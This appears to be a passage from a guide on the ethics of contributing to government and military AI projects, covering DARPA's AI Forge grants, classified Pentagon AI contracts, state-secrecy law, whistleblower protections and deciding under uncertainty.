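AI Forge is a programme of DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It pays universities to study how AI models reach their decisions, how to keep them under control and how to make them resist attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. If so, a researcher who accepts the money may do safety work that nobody else would have paid for.

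The same guide says that national security needs AI that acts "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". DARPA's *AI Forge* web page states the hypothesis that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The research therefore contributes to both capability and safety, because DARPA wants safer systems partly in order to use more of them.

Another university would be willing to take the researcher's place. DARPA received nearly 130 responses after it asked universities about their abilities and interests in June 2026, and it expects to make several awards a year. But the replacement would probably bring a different project, so she should compare her own idea with the likely runner-up, which might be a method for making autonomous systems faster to approve.

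The terms are fairly good for someone who wants to share her results. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, awards last 12 months and are capped at $1.5 million each in the first cycle, and researchers should release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. In its standard wording for fundamental research, DARPA says it doesn't expect to restrict publication. However, in its June request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA also asked universities whether they could support classified work. She should get the freedom to publish written into her university's contract.

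Open publication makes a rival less likely to see a researcher's work as a threat, because the rival can use it too. But once the work is published, she can't take it back or find out who misuses it.

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a repost of DARPA's invitation on the online forum LessWrong, called the programme "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed" in government and military systems. Someone who opposes military AI could quote the same words as a reason to refuse. People who help only on certain conditions would look at the project itself. A researcher should accept funding for a method that exposes a model's hidden objectives, provided she can publish it, and turn down work that would only make a fast autonomous weapon more dependable.

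### A firm asked for classified access without limits

Google's agreement of April 2026 is an example of nearly unlimited access. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* adds that Google promised to adjust its safety settings and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios reported that Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

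On these terms the programme gains a general-purpose model at once, and the supplier can't stop misuse and may not learn of it. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies, which Biddle obtained, do require both sides to share information. They also call for "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that the companies' next models might pose. A company that explains those dangers also tells the Pentagon what its next models will be able to do, even if the forecasts look like safety work. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised loose talk of "safety cases", doubts that the companies are as good at such forecasts as the contracts state. The forecasts also don't show what officers are doing with the current model.

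Eight companies have signed up for classified work. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes an American official who said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. A ninth supplier with an ordinary model would therefore add little risk, and its refusal would withhold very little. A supplier would add more risk if its model were much better than the others or if its weak terms became the standard for everyone else.

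Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to use their tools will see nothing wrong with "any lawful use". An opponent of the race will reject even a contract with excellent limits, because it still makes one side stronger. A firm that would help on conditions could ask for something short of a veto:

- independent reviewers with security clearances, who can see how the government uses the model
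- new safety tests whenever the government has the filters changed
- a right to stop supplying updates if the reviewers find a serious breach

If the Pentagon refuses all three, the firm cannot know whether its model is making a catastrophe more likely. It should then decline to contribute, unless it has good evidence that the firm that replaced it would be more dangerous. It should also expect to face consequences for declining, as Anthropic did.

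### An engineer in a Chinese state project

Suppose a state laboratory offers the researcher in Shanghai a job training large AI models. Her country has less computing power than the United States, so her work would probably narrow the gap. In some models of AI races, a narrower gap makes both sides less careful, while in others it makes the weaker side less likely to take a desperate gamble.

Leaving could be much harder for her than for the student. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires staff who handle secrets to get approval before travelling abroad. It also restricts where they may work and travel for a period after they leave their posts, and they must keep the secrets even after that period ends. Before accepting, she should ask whether these rules would apply to the post and how long the restrictions would last after she left.

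The way a Chinese employer recruits her could also limit her choices later. The Department of Energy's agreement bars anyone currently taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on a Genesis team. This legal category includes some state-backed schemes for attracting scientists.

An American who wants his country to stay ahead would hope she refuses, while a Chinese official with the same view of the race would urge her to accept. Conditions are worth less to her than to an American firm, because she would need a court, a journalist or an independent auditor to enforce them against the state. The argument that nobody can safely win the race applies equally to her and to an engineer in California. Her best choice is probably safety research she can publish, in a post that doesn't involve secrets. If the laboratory offers her only secret work on more capable models,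 she should turn it down while that is still easy.

Democracies restrict people too. An engineer in London can resign from a secret project, and she doesn't need permission to go on holiday. But if she unlawfully discloses the project's secrets, Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 doesn't let her argue in her defence that she acted in the public interest, and the law that protects whistleblowers doesn't cover a disclosure that is a crime.

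### What firms can do, and what individuals can do

One engineer can usually bargain only over her own job, but a firm can bargain over a whole model, control deployment by keeping the model on its own computers, and turn down one project without leaving the market. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, but it still signed the classified agreement two months later.

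Competing firms could do more together. In February OpenAI said it hoped other companies would consider the terms it had accepted, and it told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply chain risk. If every leading company insisted on the same minimum terms, the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by changing supplier. But competitors who agree to refuse a customer may break antitrust law. They would be safer publishing their terms separately, or asking Congress to write the limits into law.

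Employees have less power over the contract. More than 580 people at Google signed a letter asking the company to refuse the classified deal, and Google confirmed the deal the next day. A letter alone puts much less pressure on managers than the resignations over Project Maven did.

However, an individual can withdraw more easily than a company, because her resignation doesn't put thousands of jobs at risk, and she can report wrongdoing without waiting for a board to agree. Allies make both easier. In *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, an online discussion, one participant defended working on safety at OpenAI because the company might build superintelligence. Another replied that anybody who went there would need moral resilience and a network of colleagues willing to speak up. The same advice applies to a government laboratory, and she should find those colleagues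 before a problem arises.

### Exit conditions, written down before joining

A contributor should write down what would make her leave while she still has another offer. After two years she will have friends on the project, perhaps a mortgage, and a good explanation for each small change. A useful condition names an event that she could actually observe, and says what she will do and by when. For example:

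- If the department classifies my results, I'll ask for unclassified work and leave within three months if I don't get it.
- If a system fails a test that I ran and the programme deploys it anyway, I'll report this to the inspector general within a week.
- If I joined because a rival was racing and I see good evidence that it isn't, I'll resign.
- If my work moves from batteries to AI research, I'll reassess it within a month.

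She should give a copy to someone outside the programme who will ask her about it every six months. It is best to write it before she receives a security clearance, because afterwards she can't put secrets in it, and officials may have the right to review what she writes about her work.

She also needs to know what she could lawfully say when she left. American law protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to bodies such as Congress or an inspector general, but doesn't give them the same protection for going to a newspaper. The Department of Energy's agreement forbids confidentiality agreements that stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, and preserves their right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Under its own terms, the agreement is neither a procurement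 contract nor a grant, so a member of a Genesis team should ask a lawyer whether the law for contractors and grant recipients covers her.

Secrecy rules override much of this. Someone with a clearance may report secret wrongdoing only to people entitled to hear it. Her duty to keep secrets continues after she resigns, so she might be unable to warn the public about what made her leave. For intelligence work, the Genesis agreement requires only that secrecy agreements leave people free to report "a substantial violation of law" to Congress or an authorised official. That leaves a serious gap, because a reckless deployment may be legal.

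A bipartisan bill in Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would stop AI companies from retaliating against employees who tell the federal government about security lapses, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 unless it passes first. A draft bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation. Even if such a law passes, the right to warn the government about a company won't help much when the government itself is taking the risk.

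### When she can't tell whether she would help or harm

A contributor will sometimes answer all six questions honestly and still not know whether her work would raise or lower the risk. The length of the commitment she has to make then matters a great deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year post is equally likely to lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a billion or to raise it by 3 in a billion, and that the effect builds up evenly. If she has to stay for both years, the expected effect is zero. But suppose she can find out within six months which it is, and leaves if the work is harmful. In the bad case she has then raised the risk by only 0.75 in a billion. The expected effect is

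0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 in a billion less risk

The benefit disappears if secrecy keeps her from learning what her work does. It also disappears if all the harm happens at the start, as it might when somebody publishes a faster training method, because resigning later wouldn't undo the harm.

There is a further reason for caution when any one of several people could take an irreversible step. Suppose five laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If only one laboratory wants to go ahead, it should ask what the other four have noticed. A specialist considering a government job that all their colleagues have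 turned down should likewise ask why, though the colleagues may simply have had better offers.

Refusing to help can also leave the world more dangerous, by however much the work would have lowered the risk. Someone who turns down a post as a safety tester will probably never hear about the flaw she would have found. She can reduce this harm by doing something else useful, such as working for an independent evaluator or on ways for governments to check each other's data centres.

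When a contributor can't tell whether her work would raise or lower the risk, it makes sense to accept work that she can observe and stop, and to refuse work that she can't take back. An alignment researcher with a 12-month award from AI Forge has to decide again within a year, and by then she may know whether anybody delays a system that fails her tests. A company about to publish a powerful model's weights should wait until it has better evidence, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.
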